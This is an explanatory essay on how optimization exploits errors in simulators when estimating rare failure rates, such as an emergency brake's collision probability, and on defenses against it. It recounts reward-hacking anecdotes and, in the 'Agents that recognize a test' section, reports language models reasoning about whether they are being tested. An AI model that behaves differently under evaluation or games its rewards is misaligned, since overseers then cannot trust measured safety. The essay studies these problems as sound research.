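For example, suppose that half the versions have grippy roads and half have slippery ones. One policy scores 1 on grippy roads and 0 on slippery ones, and another does the reverse, so both have a true average of 0.5. If the researchers draw a single version, whichever policy suits its roads scores 1, so the bias is 0.5. With two versions, the winner averages 1 if both have the same kind of road and 0.5 if they differ, so the bias is 0.25. With 100 versions, it is about 0.04.

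*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the same argument to decisions based on limited data and relates the bias to overfitting in machine learning.

Simulation optimization bias is a form of sampling error, and drawing more versions of the simulator reduces it. The researchers could also get an unbiased estimate of J by scoring the winner on fresh versions not used to choose it. Neither step helps with model error. If no version includes ice, the winner will do just as well on fresh versions as it did on the original ones.

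### Validation expires as the policy changes

Optimization also changes what a simulator has to predict. Engineers usually validate the simulator with data from an existing policy, but a new policy can take the car into conditions it never encountered under the old one.

For example, suppose engineers validated the simulator without tire saturation only on gentle stops, using an old brake policy, and its predictions for those stops were correct. They then use an optimizer to find a policy that avoids needless interventions by braking as late as it safely can. In the simulator, full braking from 50 kilometers per hour stops the car in 10.7 meters, so the optimizer chooses a policy that brakes 12 meters before the obstacle. On a wet road, the real car needs 19.7 meters to stop and hits the obstacle at about 31 kilometers per hour.

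*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on training agents from recorded data, explains that optimization can lead a policy to states and actions outside the data, where the model wrongly predicts a high return. Such errors become more likely as the policy moves further from the one that produced the data. The optimizer avoids unfamiliar maneuvers whose return the simulator underestimates, but adopts those whose return it overestimates and may use them in every run. For this reason, Dann and colleagues warn that a model with 99% average accuracy can still fail on a single transition that an optimizer learns to visit repeatedly.

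Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the resulting error can look convincing. They examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported how much a data-driven policy would improve on existing practice. All but two based the estimate on a model that predicted what would have happened under the new policy. Some gave no reason to trust the model. Others argued that it was accurate on held-out data, that the historical decisions had been random, that the model was flexible enough to capture the true relationship, or that they had used separate samples to choose and evaluate the policy.

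Bastani and colleagues prove that the overstatement can be arbitrarily large even when all four conditions hold. They also simulated refugee resettlement, where officials assign people to cities with limited places to maximize employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment rule could beat random assignment, yet a standard model-based evaluation estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates of the gains on real refugee data range from 22% to 75%.

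This shows that the original method could not distinguish a real gain from none, but the published gains may still have been real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams produced new estimates that don't rely on a predictive model, and these supported gains.

Using separate samples fails when the two models share a bias. Flexible models usually include a penalty that keeps them from fitting noise, and where data are scarce, this penalty pulls their predictions toward a default value. If the true outcome there is worse than the default, both models will be too optimistic.

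In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a robot world model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of robot play, in which a robot attempted varied tasks without supervision. They measured error by how different the generated images looked from real ones. On successful runs, the errors were nearly equal, 0.084 with demonstrations and 0.082 with play. Play reduced the error from 0.080 to 0.066 on missed grasps and from 0.086 to 0.074 on collisions. An engineer who validated the two versions only on successful runs would have seen little reason to prefer either, although an optimizer might soon produce policies that miss or collide.

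### A game without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned version of a video game. In the game, built on the Doom engine, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

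Ha and Schmidhuber recorded episodes in which an agent moved at random. They trained a world model on these episodes to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the agent would die. They then searched for a controller that survived as long as possible in the world model, using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates and keeps those that score higher.

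In some runs of early experiments, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters in the world model from shooting any fireballs. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. The real game doesn't work like this. The agent also received the world model's internal state as an input, which made the model's flaws easier to manipulate. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually fail in the real game because they visit states far from the training data.

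A setting called temperature controlled how random the world model was. The researchers trained an agent at each of several temperatures, then tested each agent in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent came close to a perfect score in the world model but survived no longer in the real game than an agent moving at random, which averaged 210. Anyone who chose among the five agents by simulated score would have picked the one that did worst in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the world model was harder than the real game because fireballs moved less predictably and the agent sometimes died for no apparent reason. This made the model's errors harder to exploit,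 and the agent did better in the real game than in training.

### Exploits in hand-built physics

Hand-built simulators have the same weakness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, includes a case much like the brake. In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good solution would stop the aircraft without putting too much stress on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot.

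Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The solutions applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated that the aircraft and pilot had experienced no stress, so it gave a perfect score to some of the most violent braking possible.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that learned to swim by exploiting the simulator's arithmetic. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances motion in small steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy at every step by

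1 + (ωh)²,

where ω is the frequency of the motion in radians per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. If ωh is 0.01, each step adds only 0.01% to the energy. If ωh is 1, the energy doubles at each step. The method worked well for typical motion, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly and used the resulting free energy to shoot through the water.

When one error is fixed, the optimizer often finds another. In another project in the collection, an evolutionary algorithm searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the algorithm found a low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law.

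*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 more recent anecdotes. In one, OpenAI researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek in simulated physics. The playing area at first had no edge, and the hiders learned to run away forever, holding a wall behind them as a screen. After the researchers enclosed the area, seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Hiders learned to force ramps through the outer walls so that seekers could not use them.

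In a StarCraft combat simulator, agents learned to leave the area where the training software controlled their units. The game's built-in player, which was quite good, then took over and fought for them. The researchers saw the scores rise and thought training was working until they watched the agents play.

Tests on physical equipment can have loopholes too. Dharna and colleagues describe an algorithm that designed real electronic circuits and was supposed to produce an oscillator. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A brake tuned on a single test track could depend on some peculiarity of that track.

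The anecdotes in these collections show that different optimization algorithms exploit simulators, both learned and hand-built. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because researchers contributed them for being surprising.

The problem remains in current robotics, where researchers use generated video to train policies that act on camera images and written instructions. *WoVR* (2026) identifies hallucination, meaning generated events that would not happen in reality, as a central obstacle to such training. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes how hallucination can mislead training. If a video wrongly shows a successful grasp, the policy is rewarded for the actions that led to it and becomes more likely to repeat them. In a test by Xu and colleagues, one world model scored most failures as successes. Such a model would give an optimizer many false rewards to find.

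Exploitation doesn't always ruin the result. Yin and colleagues trained policies inside their world model and then ran them on a real robot, where success rates improved by up to 65% over the original policy. Training in an imperfect simulator can therefore produce a better policy, but only the trials on the real robot could establish the improvement.

### Searching for good policies and searching for failures

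A simulator can miss real failures or produce failures that would not happen in reality. Which error does more damage depends on what the optimizer searches for.

An optimizer tends to select policies whose failures the simulator omits. A policy that would crash on ice gets a high score in a simulator without ice, so the optimizer may choose it over a safer policy that gives up some performance on dry roads to allow for slippery ones. The chosen policy then looks safer than it is. Failures that the simulator invents lower a policy's score, so the optimizer avoids them, but this can also make the policy worse. If the simulated radar misses obstacles beside metal barriers that the real radar would detect, the optimizer may choose a braking policy that slows the vehicle needlessly whenever it passes a barrier.

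An optimizer searching for failures, as in falsification, tends to return false alarms, which are failures that occur only in the simulator. If the simulator produces the worst collisions at the metal barriers, an algorithm that minimizes the safety margin will keep returning to them. In the example of the 1,000 equally bad designs, a search for the worst design would return one with an estimated failure probability of about 4%, roughly 40 times the true value.

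Engineers can check a predicted collision on a test track, but when the simulator predicts no collision, they have no specific failure to check. False alarms can still do harm even if engineers check each one, because a search can use all its simulation runs on a failure that exists only in the simulator and never reach a real one elsewhere.

After one optimizer chooses a braking policy, a second can search for that policy's failures in the same simulator. This search can reveal weaknesses that the first optimizer overlooked, such as a pedestrian's path it never tried, but it can't reveal a collision on ice if the simulator has no ice. The first optimizer tends to choose policies whose failures the simulator omits, so the second can't find those failures.

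A simulator that is pessimistic on average doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose it understates the margin by a meter for 999 of 1,000 policies and overstates it by 3 meters for the last one. If the policies are otherwise similar, the optimizer will choose the last one.

### Agents that recognize a test

In the cases so far, the policy has been the same in the simulator and on the road, and only the surroundings have differed. An agent that can tell a test from real use may also behave differently when it is being tested. Its simulated failure probability could then be misleading even if the simulator's physics were perfect.

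*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives an example that involved no understanding. Ofria was studying digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

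Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop replicating, so they passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards. His test had removed only the fast organisms that did not respond to the inputs.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing a single test. He finally solved the problem by monitoring replication rates along each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

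A learned braking system could also exploit a simulator error. Suppose its developers reward it for caution in simulated emergencies and for a smooth ride in recordings from real roads. If simulated images lack the blur of a real camera, the system could learn to be cautious only when the image is sharp. It would then brake too late in a real emergency, despite doing well in every simulated one.

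This weakens the earlier case for leaving irrelevant details out of a simulator. Blur may have no effect on whether a car can stop, and a simulator without it could be value equivalent to reality for most policies, but not for one that uses blur as a cue. Total variation distance limits the effect of any such cue, because the probability that a given policy responds in a particular way can differ between simulator and road by no more than the distance between the distributions of observations it receives in each. If the simulator's images are visibly artificial, that distance may be too large for the limit to be useful.

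Language models can recognize a test from much subtler cues, such as an implausible story or a task that resembles a known benchmark. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes reason about whether a situation is a test, and that this can affect what they do. Evaluations of newer models have found similar signs. A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, so researchers can't work out how far to correct a measured failure rate just by counting how often the model recognizes tests. They would also need to know how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

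## How far exploitation can be bounded or prevented

A simulator can be wrong about many details and still be safe to optimize in, provided it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that very few imperfect simulators meet this standard once an optimizer can adjust its policy continuously. The resulting harm may be small, and several defenses reduce it further. But researchers designed most of these defenses to protect a policy's average score, not to estimate the probability of a rare failure accurately.

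### Why some policies end up in the wrong order

Let J(π) be the real value of policy π and Ĵ(π) its value in the simulator. In these terms, the simulator is exploitable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′).

Under the theorem, every simulator of a system with finitely many states and actions is exploitable if it meets three further conditions. First, the set of available policies must contain an open set, which means that the optimizer can start from some policy and change its action probabilities slightly in any direction. For example, a brake that applies full force with probability 70% could move to 70.1%, whereas a list of eight fixed policies allows no such change. Second, neither J nor Ĵ may be constant across the policies. Third, J and Ĵ must not be equivalent, which would mean that they rank all the policies in the same order.

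The last condition does not assume the conclusion, because two rankings can also differ when one has a tie where the other does not. The theorem rules out a simulator that fails to separate some policies without reversing any, which would be coarse but harmless to an optimizer.

The proof uses the gradients of the simulated and real scores. Suppose a braking policy has two adjustable probabilities, x for braking early and y for using full force. Near the current policy, each percentage point of x adds 3 to the simulated score and 2 to the real one, and each point of y adds 1 to the simulated score and 2 to the real one. Raising x by 1 point and lowering y by 2 points changes the simulated score by 3 − 2 = +1 and the real score by 2 − 4 = −2. The policies before and after this step are an inverted pair.

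Such a step exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. If they point the same way throughout the open set, the simulator and reality rank all policies identically, because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and its behavior in a small region determines it everywhere.

Restricting the optimizer to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because the theorem applies to those sets too. Some finite lists of policies are exceptions. The paper gives an example of three policies that every possible simulator ranks correctly, but no general test for which lists are safe.

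The theorem sets no lower limit on the size of the inversion. A simulator might rank a brake that fails in 1.0001 of 10,000 stops above one that fails in exactly 1, and the paper concedes that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety. An optimizer also won't necessarily reach an inverted pair. In the example above, an optimizer that followed the simulator's steepest direction would raise x by 3 points for every point of y, and the real score would rise by 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8.

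A correct ranking would not be enough for the authority either, because a simulator can rank every brake correctly and still underestimate how likely each one is to fail.

### The safe horizon

A relaxed definition ignores small inversions. A simulator is e-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, reality favors one by more than e and the simulator favors the other by more than e. The paper derives a safe horizon, H, within which this cannot happen:

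H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2.

The largest one-step total variation distance between the simulator and reality is d, and the score at each step lies between 0 and 1. The horizon of a task is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps.

The derivation starts from the simulation lemma. For a horizon of h steps, the simulator misstates the value of any policy by at most

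B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)d).

If the simulator scores one policy more than e above another, but the first is actually worse by more than e, the simulator's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2e. At least one error must then exceed e, which is impossible if the error bound B is at most e. Solving B = e for h gives H.

With e = 0.1 and d = 0.001, the square root is √(0.81 + 400) ≈ 20.02, and H is (1.1 + 20.02)/2, or about 10.6 steps. The highest possible total score over that horizon is also about 10.6, so the tolerance is about 1% of that score. Extending the horizon to 100 steps at the same tolerance would require d to be about 0.00001. In general, making the horizon ten times longer requires an error roughly a hundred times smaller.

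The policy with the best simulated score can fall short of the policy that performs best in reality by up to 2e, since the simulator may overrate the first by e and underrate the second by e. The harm can therefore exceed the tolerance e without meeting the definition, which requires both gaps to exceed e.

For rare failures, the guarantee allows hardly any planning. If a collision counts as 1 and the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, a d of 0.001 gives a safe horizon of about 1.1 steps, and a horizon of 1 counts only the immediate step.

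The bound is tight, because the paper constructs a pair of models that attains it, but the largest inversion for ordinary pairs can be far below it. In one three-state example with a horizon of 10 and a d of 0.81, the largest inversion was 0.66, although the bound was 8.79. Another pair had a smaller d, 0.64, but a much larger inversion, 4.35, so the less accurate simulator of the two was less exploitable.

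Using the guarantee also requires knowing d, which is a maximum over all states and actions, so a single neglected state can determine it. By the rule of three, establishing a d of 0.001 takes about 3,000 transitions from each state. Six variables with ten levels each make a million states, so the engineers would need about three billion transitions for each action.

Total variation distance is also too strict for continuous quantities. Suppose a deterministic simulator predicts a speed of 13.90 meters per second and the real car, also deterministic, travels at 13.91. The two distributions do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Dann and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance for such cases. It measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.01 meters per second. Their bounds assume that a policy's value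 changes only gradually with the state. However, a tiny change in speed can determine whether a car stops in time or collides, so a bound on failure probability may be very loose near that threshold.

### Randomizing the simulator's parameters

An optimizer cannot exploit one exact friction value if the next simulator has a different one. Muratore and colleagues based the training method SPOTA on this idea. It trains a candidate policy in one batch of randomized simulators, then several reference policies in fresh batches. If the reference policies do much better than the candidate in the simulators they were trained in, the candidate is overfitted to its batch, and the process starts again with more simulators. It stops when a statistical upper bound on the candidate's shortfall drops below a chosen threshold.

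Each policy had 40 trials on a motorized plate that has to keep a ball in the center and 10 on a cart that has to balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but in reality they failed in all but two trials on the plate and in every trial on the cart. Policies trained in randomized simulators mostly worked on the real devices without further training.

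This is good evidence that randomization protects average performance against wrong parameters. But SPOTA's bound applies only to new simulators from the same distribution, and it limits only the loss of average return. Even if 1 in 1,000 of those simulators has ice, a policy that always crashes on ice loses only a thousandth of its average score.

An objective that concentrates on the simulators in which the brake performs worst comes closer to what a brake needs. Muratore and colleagues also tested one such method, EPOpt, and found that it did better in difficult conditions, such as low friction, but somewhat worse in ordinary ones. The engineers still have to think of the difficult conditions. Even after forty successful trials in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

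### Ensembles that flag disagreement

Engineers can train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, measures it as the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the mean of all M predictions:

u(s, a) = (1/M) × Σₘ ‖f̂ₘ(s, a) − mean(s, a)‖².

The models should agree where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, their predictions are poorly constrained and may differ, but they may also be similar. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on learned substitutes for engineering computations, warns that highly correlated models give a narrow range even when their shared prediction is wrong.

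*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found that the spread between an ensemble's predictions, used as a warning of error, can be far too small. It tested a released world model of a four-legged robot, using the model's five prediction heads as the ensemble. One step ahead, the squared error was 174 times what the spread implied, so the typical error was about 13 times larger than implied. This was partly because the heads shared 89% of their parameters. Five independently trained models were twice as well calibrated 100 steps ahead, but they still greatly underestimated their error.

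Another cause was that the released model averaged the heads' predictions at each step and fed the average back to all of them, which erased their accumulated disagreement. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of outcomes fell inside the predicted range, compared with 33% when each head continued from its own predictions.

Disagreement can still show which predictions deserve less trust. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the same family of robot models and found that disagreement tracked error even among predictions the same number of steps ahead, with a correlation of at least 0.58. But the strength of this relationship depends on the data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.678 for behavior similar to that of the policy performing the task, but only 0.027 for random behavior. An optimizer exploiting the simulator is likely to move toward unfamiliar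 behavior, where disagreement is least reliable as a warning.

Disagreement between models may also be better at flagging errors in rankings than in absolute figures. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied models that simulate people's answers to questions, and measured how often they disagreed more on a wrong estimate than on a sound one. The score was 0.87 for comparisons and 0.16 lower for absolute levels, where 0.5 is chance. One likely reason is that a bias shared by all the models can cancel out in a comparison but not in an absolute level, such as a failure probability.

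### Penalties for unfamiliar states

The usual way to act on such warnings is pessimism. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern, and *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) places them among the main responses to exploitation. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step,

penalized reward = r − λu,

where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL instead ends the simulated run in a bad state whenever the policy enters an uncertain region.

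Subtracting λ times the uncertainty u from a policy's simulated score can change which policy ranks first. If a late-braking policy has a score of 100 and an uncertainty of 30, and a more cautious policy has 90 and 5, the late-braking policy scores higher at λ = 0.2, by 94 to 89. At λ = 0.5, the cautious policy scores higher, by 87.5 to 85. An ensemble that underestimates uncertainty by the same factor everywhere can still guide training, because a larger λ makes up for the error. If all the models make the same mistake, however, u is near zero and no λ helps.

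The scale matters much more when the authority uses the uncertainty to judge the result. In the example of the 1,000 equally bad brakes, the winner's estimated failure probability was typically 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the true one was 10⁻³. An authority that knew the size of the simulator's errors could add two standard deviations to the estimate, which would multiply it by ten. The result, 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, is over the limit, so the authority would correctly reject the brake. If its estimate of the standard deviation were 13 times too small, the same rule would multiply the estimated failure probability by only 1.2, and the brake would pass.

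Recent work has applied uncertainty penalties to robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the variance across an ensemble to keep a policy from relying on uncertain predictions. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced this training method for a four-legged robot, using a physics simulator in place of the real world. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the world model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty lowered that reward and narrowed the gap between the world model and the physics simulator.

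Pessimism can also keep a policy from discovering something better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays out half the time, and the recorded data contain no plays of the other. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent plays the familiar arm forever, even if the other pays far more. An agent without a penalty, trained over many plausible versions of the unknown arm, tries it briefly and then keeps to whichever is better. This loses a little if the unknown arm is worse, but trying an unfamiliar braking maneuver on the road might cause a collision.

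*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes other forms of pessimism. RAMBO trains the dynamics model to make the policy perform as badly as is plausible given the data. Another method uses uncertainty bounds from a Gaussian process to maximize return while limiting the probability of violating a safety constraint. This constraint addresses failure probability directly, unlike a penalty on average return, but it is only as reliable as the bounds.

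All these methods depend on unfamiliar conditions producing inputs that differ from the model's training data. Black ice may look like wet asphalt until the wheels lock. If the model's inputs are the same in both cases and its training data contain only asphalt, its uncertainty will be low, so the penalty will be negligible.

### Short simulated runs

Errors have less time to accumulate in a short run. Many methods therefore start the simulator from a recorded real state, run it for a few steps, and use a learned value function to estimate the score from there on. Over k steps, the estimated value is

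simulated rewards for k steps + γᵏ × estimated value of the state reached.

Shortening the simulated run does not shorten the task, so it does not by itself bring a long task within the safe horizon. It also makes the result depend more on the value function, which can be too optimistic as well. If γ is 0.99 and the value function overstates the remaining score by 20 points, the overstatement adds 19 points to the estimate from a 5-step run, but only about 1.5 to the estimate from a 256-step run.

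Ni and colleagues found that this effect can outweigh the accumulated model error. Their method, NEUBAY, has no penalty and typically runs for 64 to 512 steps, stopping early where an ensemble disagrees too much. Versions with short runs failed because they severely overestimated value. Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. It maximizes average return, and it did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage.

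Short predictions work better when the agent can correct them with fresh observations. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a few steps ahead and replans at every step. On one simulated balancing task, its predicted and actual returns differed little over 30 test episodes. But replanning cannot make up for braking that started too late.

If a three-second stop is divided into 100 steps, a 10-step run covers only 0.3 seconds. The run can contain a collision only if it starts just before one, and recordings contain few such moments. For runs that start at any other moment, the failure probability comes from the value function, which was also trained on few collisions.

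### Retraining on the new policy's data

Exploitation often shows up as soon as the new policy runs in the real world. Engineers can record those runs, retrain the simulator on them, optimize the policy again, and repeat. If 10% of stops are on wet roads, a policy that brakes too late for wet roads has a 96% chance of encountering one within 30 stops. But a condition that occurs in 1 stop in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing even in 300 stops. Retraining therefore removes frequently exploited errors much sooner than errors that cause rare failures.

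Collecting real data to correct a simulator can also mean running a suspect policy on real equipment. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) notes that data on near-failures in driving are dangerous to collect, and proposes using human judgment to repair the simulator. A person compares two simulated runs and picks the more physically realistic one, and training then makes the model more likely to generate the preferred run. People should judge realism rather than success, because a simulated robot that passes through a wall may reach its goal sooner.

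Learning a world model from scratch this way took about a million comparisons to match what could be learned from 1,000 real transitions. Repairing an existing model took fewer. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2% when the method concentrated on moves where the models in an ensemble disagreed, and to 93.2% when it did not. A program that knew the true rules stood in for the human judges, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of human mistakes.

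Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim only at obvious errors, such as objects passing through walls. Nobody could tell from a simulated stop that a hot brake pad's friction coefficient should be 0.20 instead of 0.40, because the stop looks realistic with either value.

### Training the simulator against an adversary

The adversary that Dann and colleagues propose looks for exploitable errors while the simulator is still in training, and the simulator changes to reduce the largest value gap it finds. In symbols, the aim is to find the simulator M̂ that achieves

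min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real system and V_π is the value of policy π. The absolute value means that the adversary looks for undue pessimism as well as undue optimism.

Searching all policies usually takes too much computation, so the method first replaces the adversary with a critic, a function that learns to tell real next states from simulated ones. The simulator is trained to produce next states that the critic cannot distinguish from real ones. This bounds the value error of every relevant policy, provided that none visits any state and action more than κ times as often as the data do. The bound weakens as κ, the coverage constant, grows. If a policy spends 10% of its time braking hard on wet roads, but only 0.01% of the data come from such braking, κ is at least 1,000. If the data contain no such braking, there is no guarantee.

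To find the missing data, engineers turn the search for the worst policy into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Its states, actions and dynamics are those of the real system, but the reward at each step is the simulator's one-step error. The policy that gets the most reward goes where the simulator is most wrong. They collect data with that policy, retrain the simulator, and repeat.

Dann and colleagues call the two problems formally equivalent, but their theorem proves only an upper bound. The largest value error of any policy is at most a constant times the highest reward available in the error problem. If that reward is low, no policy has a large value error. If it is high, value errors may still be small, because the simulator's errors can cancel out or have no effect on the task. In their television example, the error-seeking policy could earn a high reward by watching static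 that is irrelevant to the task.

The tests covered five simulated control tasks, including a swinging pendulum and a hopping robot. The initial training data underrepresented sensitive regions such as ground contact and joint limits. Compared with standard training, the method reduced prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For the pendulum, error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. That may be a good trade for safety, but anyone choosing a model by average error would have rejected it. However, the standard model saw only the biased initial data, so some of the gain may come from better data.

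A second experiment was fairer because both methods could collect a million steps of their own data. New policies then trained entirely inside each learned simulator. Policies trained in the adversarial method's simulator came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those trained in the standard method's simulator failed on three. In these tests, the "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, and the measure was average return.

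On real equipment, the error-seeking policy would have to run in the real world, because its reward depends on what actually happens. For a brake, it would seek out ice, overheated pads and late braking. Engineers could do some of this on a closed track with dummies, but a million steps of 30 milliseconds each would take 10,000 emergency stops, a third of the number needed to test the brake directly.

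Halving prediction error also improves the estimated probability of a rare failure less than it sounds. In the earlier example with a mean margin of 10 meters, a simulator that overstates every margin by 0.5 meters understates the failure probability by a factor of 2.3. Halving the overstatement reduces that factor to 1.5.

Engineers could adapt the original objective to failure probability by scoring only collisions. But to compute the value gap for even one policy, they would need that policy's real failure probability, which the authority wanted the simulator to estimate.

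## Estimating rare failure rates from an imperfect simulator and a few real trials

None of these defenses gives the real failure probability of a particular brake. Suppose the authority can run millions of simulated stops but only a few hundred real ones. Statistical methods for rare events can make the estimate from the simulated stops much more precise, but they reduce only sampling error. Correcting model error requires real stops, and how much a few hundred help depends on what the authority is willing to assume about the conditions it hasn't tested.

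### Making collisions common in the simulator

Importance sampling makes collisions common in the simulator and then corrects for their extra frequency. Instead of drawing conditions from their realistic distribution P, engineers draw them from a distribution Q that favors collisions. Each run gets the weight

w = P(conditions) / Q(conditions),

and the estimated failure probability is the total weight of the runs that end in a collision, divided by the number of runs.

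Suppose engineers use the simulator whose margins average 10 meters with a standard deviation of 2.5 meters, but choose harder conditions that reduce the average to zero without changing the spread. Half the runs now end in a collision. A run with a margin of m meters has a weight of e^(1.6m − 8), so a collision that the car almost avoided counts as about 1/3,000 of a collision, and one in which it needed 2 more meters of road counts as about 1/73,000. Engineers need about 450 of these runs to estimate the failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative standard error of 10%, compared with about 3.2 million runs under ordinary sampling.

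Choosing Q is hard when nobody knows in advance which conditions cause collisions. Multilevel splitting approaches those conditions in stages. It sets a series of falling thresholds for the margin and estimates the probability of reaching each threshold from the previous one. A failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ becomes four steps of 1 in 10 and one of about 1 in 3, each common enough to measure. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard thresholds with a gradually stronger preference for low margins. If neighboring stages overlap enough, the squared relative error of the resulting estimate grows with the number of stages, and so only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the failure probability. With ordinary sampling, it grows with 1/p.

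This precision applies only to the simulator's own failure probability. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues take the distribution of operating conditions as given, so every failure falls within the modeled conditions by definition. In the simulator without ice, importance sampling converges on 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, while the real failure probability is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

In principle, weights could also correct model error, if P described reality and Q described the simulator. But engineers would need to know how probable each simulated run is in reality. Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* that such weights can become enormous when the two distributions differ. And if the simulator never produces an icy stop, there is no such run to give extra weight.

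### Checking a cheap simulator with a better one

Engineers often have both a fast, rough simulator and a slow, accurate one. Li and Xiu's hybrid rule runs the slow one only where the fast one might get the sign of the margin wrong.

1. Choose a threshold c.
2. Draw many conditions from their realistic distribution and run the fast simulator on all of them.
3. If the fast simulator's margin is below −c, count a failure. If it is above c, count a success.
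4. If the margin lies between −c and c, run the slow simulator and use its result instead.
5. Divide the number of failures by the number of conditions.

A run can end up in the wrong category only if the fast simulator's error is larger than c. To keep the probability of such runs below a tolerance ε, Li and Xiu require a threshold above

c = ‖error‖ₚ / ε^(1/p).

Here the engineers choose p, which must be at least 1, and ‖error‖ₚ is the p-th root of the average of |error|^p. With p = 2, ‖error‖ₚ is the root mean square error.

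If the fast brake simulator has a root mean square error of 0.01 meters and the tolerance is 10⁻⁵, the threshold is 0.01/√0.00001, or about 3.2 meters. About 0.3% of simulated margins are within that distance of zero, so a million fast runs require about 3,100 slow ones.

The threshold depends heavily on how engineers measure the error. If they knew only that the average absolute error was 0.01 meters (the case p = 1), the threshold would be 1,000 meters and they would have to check every run. If they knew that the error never exceeded 0.01 meters, a threshold of 0.01 meters would be enough.

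The checks could also be real stops on a test track, each recreating one simulated condition. Li and Xiu cite a rule of thumb that a reasonable estimate needs at least 10 failures, so a brake with a failure rate near the authority's limit would need about 100,000 fast runs. Checking 0.3% of them would take about 310 real stops, compared with 30,000 for a direct test.

That saving depends on the root mean square error across all stops being 0.01 meters, but Li and Xiu concede that engineers rarely know a surrogate's accuracy. Suppose the fast simulator ignores ice but is otherwise perfect, and so overstates the margin by 8 meters in 1 stop in 1,000. Its root mean square error is then 0.25 meters, which raises the threshold to 80 meters, and every run needs checking. Engineers who had measured the error only on ordinary stops would think a threshold of 3.2 meters was enough. They would miss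 more than 98% of the icy collisions, because the fast simulator predicts margins above 3.2 meters for nearly all of them.

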